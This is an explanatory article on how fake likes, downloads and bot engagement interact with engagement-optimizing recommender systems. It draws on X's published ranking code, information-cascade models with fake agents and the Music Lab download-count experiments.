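# Can Fake Popularity Steer Recommender Systems That Optimize for Engagement?

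## How likes and views become a ranking

A recommender system is software that picks, from a very large stock of items, the few that one person will see, and puts them in order. Recommenders fill social media feeds, queue up the next video and sort app stores, music charts and shop listings. Many are called engagement-optimizing because they base the order on engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time that an item has already received or that the software predicts it will receive. The name exaggerates slightly, because platforms also remove spam, for example, and stop a single author from filling the whole page. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray wrote in 2022 that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", a remark repeated in *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering.

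Engagement is easy to fake. A musician can buy plays, a developer can run a script that downloads an app ten thousand times, and a political campaign can set AI-run accounts to comment on its own posts. They hope the false engagement will put the item in front of real people, some of whom will click and bring it more exposure. But if real people find the item dull and scroll on, the false lead shrinks. The outcome depends on how people respond to signs of popularity and on how the ranking software turns engagement into exposure.

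### Why popularity stands in for quality

Nobody can listen to every new song before choosing one, so people rely on the choices of others. Social proof is evidence of other people's choices or approval, such as a like count, that someone uses to judge quality. Platforms use it too, because downloads are easier to measure than quality. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, describe the common expectation that good items attract early choosers, which makes those items more visible and attracts more choosers, until the best items reach the top.

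Copying other people's choices can be sensible. A buyer who finds two similar kettles, one with 2,000 sales and one with three, can treat the difference as evidence, since some of the 2,000 buyers presumably compared the two. When the evidence from earlier choices outweighs a person's own impression, it is rational to copy, and a run of such choices is called an information cascade. But someone who merely copies adds a sale without adding information, so 2,000 sales may reflect the independent judgment of only a handful of early buyers.

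People also copy in order not to stand out. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) re-examines the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which each subject heard five to eight of Asch's helpers give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Subjects still answered correctly most of the time, but they repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time. That share fell to 9% when one other person in the group gave the right answer.

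Popularity can be a misleading sign of quality even when nobody fakes it. Ciampaglia and colleagues simulated a market of 1,000 items, each with a quality score between 0 and 1. At each step, a simulated user chose an item by popularity rank with a probability that the researchers varied, and otherwise by quality. The average quality of the chosen items was about 0.67 when users chose only by quality and 0.5, no better than random, when they chose only by popularity. Mixing the two gave better results than quality alone only in a narrow range, where users gave moderate attention to lower-ranked items and about 30% of choices followed popularity. When users gave lower-ranked items less attention, they settled too early on whichever items happened to lead at the start.

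Fake engagement exploits this reliance on other people's choices. Synthetic social proof is produced by bots, paid accounts or AI agents instead of independent people. Seeding means adding false engagement to an item to attract real engagement. Seeders usually act early, because ten false likes boost a post with five real likes far more than one with five thousand.

### From a stock of posts to a feed

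X (formerly Twitter) has published large parts of the code behind its "For You" feed since 2023, so it is the best place to see how a recommender works. But in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of the code and found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, list or setting missing from the release, including the ranking model. Other platforms' systems may differ in detail.

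Each time someone opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 in the 2025 code, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with its May 2026 code, it finds the strangers' posts by using one model to condense the viewer's past engagement into a list of numbers and another to condense each post into a similar list, then searching for the posts that best match the viewer. In practice, this ties what people see to what similar people have already engaged with. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) represents this with two quantities: how closely a viewer's retweets over the past month resemble those of other users, and what share of those users' retweets went to a given account. An account that has received much of similar people's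 attention is more likely to reach the viewer.

A ranking model then estimates the probability that this particular viewer will like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, watch its video and so on. X's May 2026 documentation lists 15 such actions, including four negative ones: marking the post as uninteresting, muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post.

A formula turns the predictions into one score:

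S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight that the platform gives that action. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A post with a 12% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 and ranks just below it. Hostile actions have negative weights, which lower the score. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights reflect the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. They also note that because the terms are simply added, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies.

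The system then adjusts the sum. By default, the 2025 code multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and lowers the scores of repeated posts from one author. A recommender may also test new items on a small audience, since it has no record of how people respond to an item nobody has seen. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, describes such a test, in which the software could lift one post toward position 15 or 16 in a feed if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 impressions. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, also based on an AI-assisted reading, that by December 2026 this boost covered new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers and reached only people who read the post's language. Neither reading is evidence about testing on other platforms.

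Finally, the system records how viewers respond to the post. Some like it, some reply and most do nothing. The system uses each viewer's engagement history in its next predictions for that viewer. The ranking model also learns what is relevant from users' sequences of engagement, so when engineers retrain it on new data, past likes affect its predictions for everyone.

### Where a false like enters

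False engagement can act in two ways. One is the visible-count effect, the change in people's choices caused by seeing a popularity figure. It occurs after the software has ranked the posts, when a viewer sees "12,000 likes" beneath one and perhaps gives it a second look. Hiding the figure would remove the effect.

The ranking effect is the change in who is shown an item because engagement fed the ranking system, and it can occur even if no counts are displayed. Fake engagement can affect which items the system considers as candidates. If a system matches people by their past retweets, fake accounts can resemble a target group by retweeting what its members retweet, and whatever the fake accounts then promote is more likely to become a candidate for the real members. Fake engagement can also affect a small trial of a post. A post with 5 likes from 100 views has a like rate of 5%, and ten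 fake accounts that each view and like it raise the rate to nearly 14%. JOPR found a mode in X's code that would pick new posts for trial by sampling from estimated like rates, though X leaves it off by default. Finally, fake engagement can enter the training data, where it may raise the model's later predictions for the post or for similar posts.

The two effects can reinforce each other. A false count may lead a real user to like an item, and that like then counts toward the ranking. This makes it hard to tell which effect was responsible after an incident on a live platform, but an experimenter can separate them by changing only the displayed count or only the order.

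In a chart sorted by total downloads, every fake download counts in full. A personalized feed ranks posts by what each viewer will probably do, so a large like total need not raise a post's score. JOPR stresses that X's weights multiply the predicted probability of a like, not the number of likes a post has. Ten thousand fake likes therefore add nothing to that formula directly, and help only if they change the predictions, the pool of posts considered for ranking or the behavior of people who see the count.

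It is less clear whether like totals reach X's predictions by some other path. Li and Gao report that the 2023 ranking model took in several thousand facts about the viewer, the author, the post and past engagement. X's May 2026 documentation lists engagement counts among the data the software fetches for each candidate, but does not state that the ranking model receives them. It also states that X has removed every "hand-engineered feature", meaning every input that engineers devised. This makes a direct role for the like total less likely but does not rule it out.

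### Exploitable by design, or poorly policed

Fake engagement can harm a platform because the platform is poorly policed, meaning it fails to catch enough of the fakes. It can also do harm because the platform is exploitable by design, meaning its ranking rule amplifies the effect of the fakes that get past detection instead of damping it. The word "exploitable" alone can describe either problem, but they need different fixes.

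Suppose that 100 fake likes go undetected on each of two platforms. On the first, they bring the post 50 extra views from real people, who ignore it, so it spreads no further. On the second, they bring 5,000 extra views, which draw enough real likes to bring another 20,000 views. Better detection would help the second platform because an attacker would have to buy more likes for the same result, but each fake like that still went undetected would bring as many extra views as before.

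X's 2023 code had a rule that limited the effect of fake likes. Bekavac and Mayer found that the software normally showed a stranger's post only if it had social proof, meaning a like or a follow from someone in the viewer's network. Likes from a thousand accounts with no tie to the viewer could not meet that requirement. But the code exempted authors with the blue checkmark, which anyone could buy through a subscription.

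### When a false lead lasts

How much a fake is worth also depends on how long its effect survives. Van de Rijt gives an exact condition for a line of people who choose, one after another, between two options, A and B, each seeing how many earlier people chose which. Write s for A's share of past choices and P(s) for the probability that the next person picks A. A's lead can last only if

P(s) ≥ s

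In words, the next choosers must pick A at least as often as its current share of past choices. This is the lock-in condition.

Van de Rijt's example shows how hard this condition is to meet. Suppose 15% of people would choose A without seeing what others chose, but chance or a seeder gives A a 95% share at the start. If the next people weigh their own taste and the crowd's choices equally, they choose A about 55% of the time, halfway between 15% and 95%. The false lead has more than tripled A's appeal, but the condition still fails because 55% is less than 95%. If this second group is as large as the first, A's share falls to 75%, the average of the two. The third group sees a smaller lead and chooses A about 45% of the time, and A's share keeps falling until B leads.

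The result also holds when people don't weight the crowd and their own taste equally. If they put weight c on the crowd and 1 − c on their own taste, then P(s) = c × s + (1 − c) × 15%. For any share s above 15%, P(s) is below s unless c equals 1, meaning people ignore their own taste entirely. When c is below 1, copying the crowd slows the correction but doesn't prevent it.

The delay can still be worth paying for. With the even split and people choosing one at a time, a 95% share built on 100 choices takes roughly 420 more choices to drop to half. X's 2025 code removed posts from the main ranking after 48 hours, and a post with a modest audience might never collect that many choices in that time. Van de Rijt acknowledges that people who can manipulate popularity figures may profit from a temporary disturbance.

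The arithmetic applies when everyone can see both options, but a recommender decides what people see. Suppose each person sees only the picks of two earlier choosers, drawn at random. With A at 95%, about 90% of people see A twice, so they can only choose A. Even if only 15% of the rest prefer A, it gets about 92% of the next choices, compared with 55% before. The lead still erodes, but far more slowly. If at least half of the people who see both options pick A, perhaps because a visible count sways them, the lead does not erode at all. When van de Rijt restricted exposure this way in a version of the experiment, the inferior option became locked in in two of seven cases. How steeply exposure rises with past share (the feedback exponent in simple popularity models) can therefore matter more than how readily people copy.

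Comparing one episode of seeding with another takes four pieces of information:

- How large was the false signal, both in absolute terms and against the real engagement that the item had at the time?
- Did it act on people, through a visible count, or on the ranking, or on both?
- How long did the effect last once the false engagement stopped?
- What would have blunted it? Hiding a count does nothing against fakes that work through the ranking, and a better ranking rule does not stop people from being impressed by a large number.

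## Two models of a herd and what fake participants do to it

Two simple models help show when Van de Rijt's condition for a false lead to last will hold. In an information cascade, people infer so much from earlier choices that they stop using their own judgment. One or two fake participants at the start can be enough to set off a cascade. Under popularity feedback, people may judge for themselves, but the ranking determines which items they see. The number of fakes a seeder needs then grows with the competing item's real engagement.

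### Why two matching choices can be enough

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, which may be wrong, and can see where earlier people went but not why. Ninety-nine of the hints favor B, but the one person whose hint favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a hint for A. Since all hints are equally reliable, that hint and her own hint for B cancel out, so she follows the initial odds and picks A. She would have gone there whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. The same is true of everyone after, and all 100 end up at A. A single fake customer choosing A first would have had the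 same effect.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) reach a similar result in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* without the initial lean toward one option. An item is good or bad with equal probability, and each person forms a private impression that is right with probability p. If p = 0.7, a favorable impression has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, meaning it is 2.33 times as likely if the item is good as if it is bad. An unfavorable impression has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Under Bayes' rule, each person starts from even odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of everything they know.

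The first person knows only their own impression and follows it, so everyone can infer it from the choice. Suppose that person adopts the item. If the second person's impression is also favorable, the odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44 and they adopt. If it is unfavorable, the odds are 2.33 × 0.43 = 1, an exact tie. Assume for now that people follow their own impression in a tie, so that the second choice also reveals an impression. When both have adopted, a third person with an unfavorable impression calculates

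1 × 2.33 × 2.33 × 0.43 = 2.33

The item is still 70% likely to be good, so the third person adopts it despite their own bad impression. The fourth person learns nothing from that choice and does the same, as does everyone after them.

An adoption and a rejection cancel out, so a cascade starts as soon as one choice leads the other by two. A bad item sets off an adoption cascade with probability 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025) accordingly gives the chance of a correct cascade as 0.84. Bikhchandani and colleagues have people toss a coin in a tie, which makes each choice less informative, and their formula puts the bad item's chance at about 25%. A crowd of any size can therefore settle on the wrong choice without any cheating.

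Inside a cascade, the next person picks the leading item with certainty. The lock-in condition holds at any share, and the lead never erodes by itself. But the ten-thousandth adoption adds no more evidence than the third, so Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the conformity as brittle. In their version, one piece of public information weaker than a single person's private impression can break a cascade that millions have joined. Using an accuracy of 0.75, they calculated the chance that the 1,000th person is in the correct cascade. It is 0.81 with no public evidence, 0.86 with an average of one release per 1,000 people, and 0.98 with ten. They also cite a New Mexico village where the share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that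 the corn tasted worse.

A seeder who starts a cascade therefore gets a large crowd with little effort, but a few credible bad reviews may end the cascade. Asch's experiments suggest that real people also rely on their own judgment more than the perfectly rational crowd in this model does.

### Fakes who always adopt

Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, add participants who adopt whatever the item's quality. Each person in line is fake with some fixed probability. Everyone knows this probability, but nobody can tell which choices are fake. With 20% fakes and the same accuracy of 0.7, the chances that the next person adopts, before any cascade starts, are:

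- if the item is good, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76
- if the item is bad, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

The likelihood ratio of an adoption drops from 2.33 to 0.76/0.44 = 1.73. A rejection is as informative as before, because only genuine people reject. Its probability is 0.24 for a good item and 0.56 for a bad one, so its likelihood ratio is still 0.24/0.56 = 0.43.

Two adoptions in a row are still just enough to start a cascade. A third person with an unfavorable impression calculates the odds that the item is good as 1.73 × 1.73 × 0.43 = 1.28, or a 56% chance. The fakes do raise a bad item's chance of an adopt cascade, from 16% to 26%, summed over every sequence of choices that ends in one.

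If the share of fakes rises further, two adoptions eventually stop being enough. They outweigh one unfavorable impression only if the likelihood ratio of an adoption is above √2.33 = 1.53, and it reaches that value when fakes make up about 31% of the line. Poojary and Berry give the general rule. With α = p/(1 − p), a run of r adoptions stops being enough when the share of fakes reaches

(α − α^(1/r)) / (α^(1 + 1/r) − 1)

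If private signals are 70% accurate, it takes three adoptions in a row to start a herd when more than 31% of participants are fake, four above 48% and five above 58%.

Adding fakes can therefore hurt whoever sends them. Extra fakes make adoptions more frequent but less convincing. Between two thresholds, the required run stays the same length, so the added adoptions help the sender. At a threshold, the required run grows by one while the share of fakes hardly changes. By the paper's equations, a bad item's chance of an adopt cascade falls from about 37% just below the 31% threshold to about 21% just above it.

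A separate theorem in the paper covers very small shares of fakes and depends on ties. Without fakes, an adoption cancels a rejection. If an adoption might be fake, the rejection weighs slightly more, so the sequence adopt, reject, reject is enough to start a reject cascade, which it wasn't before. At an accuracy of 0.7, a bad item's chance falls from 15.5% to 13.8% as soon as fakes are possible, and it recovers once they exceed about 2% of the line. The possibility of fakes also hurts honest sellers, because a good item's chance falls from 84% to 75%.

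The sharp drops come from treating every genuine impression as equally strong. If some people had firmer impressions than others, they would stop copying at different shares of fakes, and the drops would spread out. A more robust result is that, at this accuracy, fakes whose share is known never give a bad item more than about a 37% chance, and the chance settles near 34% as fakes approach 100% of the line.

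That ceiling holds only if the fakes arrive at random, and a seeder has no reason to scatter them. If people assume that 20% of choices are fake and spread evenly, two fakes at the start trigger an adopt cascade every time. The number of fakes needed grows only slowly as people become more suspicious. People who believe that nine choices in ten are fake would still join after 21 adoptions in a row, because even a few genuine people with bad impressions would probably have broken the run by then. This reasoning works only if people can see rejections. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a summary figure can replace the full history if it gives the difference between adoptions and rejections. A like count does not, because it leaves out everyone who scrolled past, so a viewer who sees 21 likes cannot tell whether 21 people or 5,000 saw the post.

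A rival may also send fakes who always reject. *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (Han, 2024) extends the model to include both types. If 20% of the line always adopts and 10% always rejects, an adoption favors a good item by 1.68 to 1, and a rejection favors a bad one by 1.90 to 1, compared with 2.33 to 1 without fake rejecters. In Han's calculations, adding fake rejecters lowers a bad item's chance of an adopt cascade for most shares of fake adopters and makes the sudden drops smaller. The thresholds shrink in proportion to the share of the line that isn't fake rejecters, so with 10% fake rejecters the 31% threshold becomes 28%.

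### When people misjudge the share of fakes

All of these results assume that people know how common fakes are. If they instead believe there are none, they give each adoption its full weight of 2.33 and join as soon as adoptions lead by two. But with 20% fakes, the next participant before a cascade adopts a bad item 44% of the time instead of 30%. Adoptions of the bad item then get two ahead before rejections do with probability 0.44² / (0.44² + 0.56²), or 38%. The table gives the chance that a bad item starts an adopt cascade when accuracy is 0.7.

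| Actual share of fakes | People know the share | People believe it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 26% | 38% |
| 31% | 36% | 53% |
| 32% | 22% | 55% |
| 50% | 27% | 78% |

For trusting people, more fakes always mean a greater chance of being fooled, and the drop at 31% disappears. The column's figures may even be too low, because they are based on the assumption that once people have settled on rejecting, they dismiss any later adoption as a mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat choices that nobody should be making the same way. If people took those adoptions seriously, fakes would keep making them reconsider bad items they had rejected. Nothing would make them reconsider in an adopt cascade, because fakes never reject, so every bad item would eventually end up in one.

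Believing that there are no fakes is a large error. Whether a small error about their share matters depends on how people learn, and two papers reach opposite answers. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies a large population in which each person starts with a private impression of a product. People then repeatedly meet others at random and see whether those people recommend it. They differ in taste, and they never find out for themselves how good the product is. Quality can take any value in a range, and cascades do not arise. If people know the share of fake recommenders, the fakes do no lasting harm and everyone learns the true quality. But if people underestimate that share even slightly, everyone eventually becomes certain that the product has the highest possible quality, whatever its real quality.

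In a simplified example, quality runs from 0 to 1, and genuine people who believe the quality is q recommend the product with frequency q. Fakes always recommend it and make up 10% of the population, but everyone thinks they make up 9%. If people believe the quality is 0.2, they expect to see recommendations 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.2 = 27.2% of the time, but they actually see them 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 28% of the time. They consider only one explanation, that the product is a little better than they thought, and raise their estimate to about 0.209. Genuine people then recommend it a little more often, so the observed frequency again exceeds the expected one and the estimate rises again. The estimate keeps rising toward 1, the only value at which the two frequencies match.

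The estimate climbs slowly, taking about 63 rounds in this example to go from 0.2 to 0.6. Frick and colleagues point out that a small enough error has only a small effect over any fixed period. The estimate for a post that disappears from feeds within days may never move far, while a restaurant's rating or an app's reputation has years to drift.

They also find that small errors do no harm when quality can take only a few values. If the product in the example could only have a quality of 0.2 or 1, people would expect 27.2% at 0.2 and 100% at 1. The observed 28% is much closer to 27.2%, so their estimate would stay at 0.2. The more values quality can take, the smaller the error needed to start the climb.

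A few people who know the true share of fakes can protect the rest if they also know exactly how many others have it wrong. They then learn the true quality, and their behavior keeps the others close to it, provided the others are only slightly wrong about the share of fakes. If the informed group is even slightly wrong about how many others are mistaken, this protection can fail completely.

Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, find that small errors are mostly harmless. In their model, people choose one after another from a finite set of actions, as in a cascade model, and the world has two possible states. If people's beliefs about others are close enough to correct, everyone ends up certain of the truth. In one example, 80% of people read evidence correctly, the rest slant it toward one side, and nobody is aware of the slant, yet everyone still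 learns the truth however strong the slant is.

This result assumes that some people, a tenth of the population in the example, act only on their own impressions, and that everyone else believes such people exist. Their independent choices keep adding new evidence to the record, so no cascade can form and errors cannot keep compounding. Frick and colleagues also trace the disagreement to whether new evidence keeps arriving. In their main model, people receive one private impression at the start and afterwards learn only from one another. When people instead keep receiving private evidence, beliefs again follow the true quality and small errors have small effects, unless that evidence is very weak.

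Fake engagement should therefore have the most lasting effect where people judge an item mainly by its popularity. Users may never find out whether a supplement works or whether a stranger's account is trustworthy, but someone who installs a flashlight app learns within seconds whether it turns on the light. If enough of the app's users leave honest ratings, even people who badly underestimate the number of fakes get evidence that the seeder does not control.

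### When popularity decides what people see

The cascade models let everyone consider the item. On a chart or in search results, an item that ranks low may never get that chance. Consider two items that compete for the same audience, and write x for the odds in favor of the worse one, meaning its share of engagement divided by the better item's share. A share of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. A simple rule for the next round is

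future odds = k × xᵃ

Here k is relative quality. When k = 1/2, people who see the worse item choose it half as often as people who see the better item choose that one. The feedback exponent a determines how strongly the ranking rewards popularity. If one item has twice the engagement of the other, it gets about 1.4 times as many views when a = 0.5, twice as many when a = 1 and four times as many when a = 2.

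This rule is an illustration with invented numbers. It has the same two steps as trial-offer market models, in which popularity affects which item a person tries and quality affects whether the person keeps it. It ignores chance, so every round turns out exactly as the odds predict.

The false lead lasts if the future odds are at least as high as the current ones, which is van de Rijt's condition written in odds. For exponents above 1, this requires x to be at least (1/k)^(1/(a − 1)). The table gives the results for k = 1/2. The last two columns give the number of fake votes the worse item needs to reach the threshold, first when the better item has 10 real votes and the worse has 5, then when they have 1,000 and 500.

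| Exponent a | What happens to the worse item | Fakes needed at 10 and 5 | Fakes needed at 1,000 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at a 20% share from any start | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 1 | Shrinks toward zero from any start | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 1.5 | Wins if it starts above an 80% share | 35 | 3,500 |
| 2 | Wins if it starts above a 67% share | 15 | 1,500 |

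With an exponent of 1, exposure is proportional to popularity, and the worse item's odds halve each round, so doubling its initial odds gives the seeder exactly one more round. A lower exponent corrects a false lead faster, but it permanently leaves the worse item with a fifth of the engagement. If the ranking ignored popularity and showed both items equally, the worse item would keep a third. Designers who lower the exponent, for example by ranking on quality per view, let the worse item keep some engagement in exchange for protection from seeding.

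When the exponent is above 1, a few votes can decide which item wins. Suppose a = 1.5, the better item has 10 real votes and the worse one has 5, and the chart uses only the latest round of choices, as a daily chart might. A seeder who buys 30 votes for the worse item brings the count to 35 against 10, which gives that item odds of 3.5. Its odds then fall to 3.3, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5, and the better item takes the lead in the sixth round. If the seeder buys 40 votes, the odds start at 4.5, rise to 4.8, 5.2, 6.0, 7.3 and 9.8, and pass 15 in the sixth round. Deleting the 40 fake votes after the first round would change nothing, because the later rankings depend only on votes from real people. Deleting them before anyone saw the chart would return the count to 5 against 10, and the better item would win.

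The number of fake participants needed grows in proportion to the real engagement. A platform could therefore wait until an item has enough real engagement before letting popularity affect its rank, but new items would then need another way to reach their first audience.

A visible count can reduce the number of fake votes a seeder needs. So far, k has stayed at 1/2 however popular the worse item looks. If a large number beside the item makes people more willing to choose it, and k rises to 0.7, the threshold at an exponent of 1.5 falls from an 80% share to about 67%. The seeder then needs 16 fake votes at the smaller counts instead of 35. Hiding the count would restore the 80% threshold but not remove it, because the ranking would still favor the leader.

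Chance matters most while the counts are small. With counts of 10 and 5, a few real people with unusual tastes can push an item over a threshold or pull it back, so 30 fake votes might succeed and 40 might fail. With thousands of votes, these effects mostly average out. The rule also fits some platforms better than others. On a download chart, most visitors see roughly the same order, so one exponent can fairly summarize how views rise with popularity. A personalized feed shows the same post to different people for different reasons, so a burst of likes may raise its exposure sharply in one group and not at all in another.

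## Music Lab: swapping the download counts of 48 songs

Whether a false lead lasts depends on how strongly real people react to a popularity count, and in a model that reaction is only an assumption. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, three researchers at Columbia University, set out to measure it with a website they built called Music Lab. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) reported on 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors saw a menu of 48 songs. Clicking on a title played the song, and the visitor then rated it from one to five stars and decided whether to download it for free. To keep visitors from arriving with a favorite, the researchers left out bands that toured widely. A student radio DJ and a music editor checked the list and recognized none of the names.

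### Eight runs of the same market

The researchers sent about a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They sent about a tenth to each of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero, and visitors never saw the counts from the other seven. Random assignment made the groups alike, so the worlds were effectively eight runs of the same market. The independent group's downloads measured each song's appeal, meaning how well it does when nobody knows what others chose.

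The team tried two layouts, each with about 7,000 visitors. One was a grid that showed each visitor the songs in a random order, so popularity could influence visitors only through the download count beside each title. The other was a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, so a download could also move a song up the page. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives figures for both. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequally downloads were distributed, from 0 when every song has the same share to nearly 1 when a single song has them all.

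| | Grid in random order | List sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor plays the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor plays a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In the grid, the download count alone gave the leading song about three times the audience of a middling one. In the sorted list, the count and the position together gave it about ten times as much. Every world with the sorted list ended up more unequal than any world with the grid.

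Which songs became popular also varied between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured this as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. The difference was larger between worlds that showed download counts than between random halves of the independent group. It was about 50% larger in the sorted list than in the grid, although that comparison narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

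A song's place on the chart therefore depended partly on who happened to arrive early, which someone seeding fake downloads would hope to exploit. The researchers expected bands to try this, so they let each visitor add only one download per song to the displayed count, discarded the data of anyone who had heard about the site from a band, and checked the server logs for traffic from bands' own pages.

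Teenagers may be unusually likely to follow a crowd, so Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted-list version with 2,930 older and more international visitors. These visitors liked different songs, but the counts again made success more unequal and harder to predict. They also played about seven songs each, compared with three or four for the teenagers, and a song's success varied less between their worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening prevented appealing songs from going unnoticed.

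### The chart turned upside down

In a further experiment, published in 2008 as *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts falsified the download counts. It involved 12,207 people and used the sorted list. After a start-up period had produced a real chart, the researchers reversed it in two worlds. They swapped the counts of the top song, which had 128 downloads, and the bottom song, which had 9, then those of the second and 47th songs, and so on down the list. Another world kept its true counts, and an independent group saw none. The researchers then followed 9,996 people across these four worlds, or about 2,500 in each. They never changed the counts again, so every later change came from a real download.

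The swap raised the bottom song's displayed count by 119 downloads, 13 times the song's real total, and lowered the top song's count by the same number. It influenced listeners through both the displayed counts and the order of the list, because the new top song moved to the head of the page.

The song that had been first began to recover, and Salganik and Watts projected that it would eventually regain first place. The song that had been second came back only to about 20th. The rank correlation between the chart and the songs' appeal, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.82 in the world with true counts and only 0.40 and 0.45 in the reversed worlds. Visitors to the reversed worlds also downloaded about a quarter fewer songs, about 2,180 per world compared with 2,898 in the unchanged one.

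Salganik and Watts point out a conflict between each band's interest and everyone's. Any one band gains by inflating its count, because more people will hear its song. But visitors play only a few songs each and rely on the chart to find ones worth keeping. If enough bands cheat, visitors use their few plays on songs they don't want, and the bands compete for fewer downloads.

The drop of a quarter probably shouldn't be carried over to real markets, though. A complete reversal is about the most misleading chart possible, whereas the order of the list would not change at all if all 48 bands bought the same number of fake downloads. The reversal also took real downloads away from the appealing songs, which a buyer of fake downloads cannot do. On the other hand, a real seeder can keep buying, while the researchers interfered only once.

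### The same data, read as a recovery

Van de Rijt reanalyzed these data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Under Van de Rijt's condition, a lead lasts only if the next people to choose pick the option at least as often as its current share. The reversal created 24 pairs of swapped songs and put the less appealing song ahead in 20 of them. In all 20, the false lead shrank in both reversed worlds. The hardest test was the pair at the extremes, where the best song had to climb from the bottom of a page that people had to scroll. Among the second half of visitors, the best song drew 75 downloads against 74 for the song that had taken its place in one world, and 99 against 58 in the other.

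Both readings fit the numbers, because the charts were still badly wrong when the experiment ended but were improving. The 75 to 74 result was a success for the seeder, since the least popular song on the site matched the most popular one among people who arrived long after the false count was set. That would have pleased a band that wanted a month of attention.

Van de Rijt also split the downloads from the 2006 experiments into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely each half correlated with the songs' appeal. In the grid, where popularity showed only as a number, the average correlation over the eight worlds rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost exactly the 0.79 that a similar number of independent downloads would give. In the sorted list, where popularity also set the order, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent downloads. So the crowd had nearly finished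 correcting itself in the grid but was further from doing so in the sorted list.

The only world whose correlation fell, from 0.52 to 0.46, also used the sorted list. In both halves, its visitors downloaded a song that was unremarkable elsewhere more often than the song that led all seven other worlds. Van de Rijt acknowledges that this conflicts with the claim of self-correction and that one case is not enough to tell whether it was chance.

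Salganik and colleagues had judged that more visitors would not have changed their results much, because the Gini coefficients had leveled off. But a Gini coefficient measures only how unequal the shares are, not which song holds which share, so it can stay the same while a better song replaces a worse one at the top. Van de Rijt accepts that download counts exaggerate the success of popular songs and make the size of that success hard to predict. The dispute is over whether the counts can permanently keep a worse song ahead of a better one.

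### Leads that shrink

The reanalysis covers other experiments in which people chose after seeing a false or mistaken majority. The table shows what share of earlier choices favored the promoted option and what share of the next people to choose picked it.

| Experiment | Share of earlier choices | Share of next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Asch's lines, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| Asch's lines, one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
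| Guessing an urn, large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| Guessing an urn, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petitions, over a million signatures against under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| Wine with vinegar against wine without | 88% | 17% |

The next share is lower than the earlier one in every row, so each lead would have shrunk if the experimenters had let it continue. Asch's setting was a harsh test, and his figure of 37% is toward the high end of the results from 133 later conformity studies.

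The urn experiment is directly relevant to the cascade models. Subjects sat at computers in groups of 20 or 40. One urn held mostly red balls and another held mostly blue. One of the two was chosen at random, and each subject privately saw one ball from it before guessing which urn it was. Subjects could see all earlier guesses and earned money for a correct one. Many trusted their own ball even when the earlier guesses should have outweighed it, which reduced their earnings but gave later subjects new evidence.

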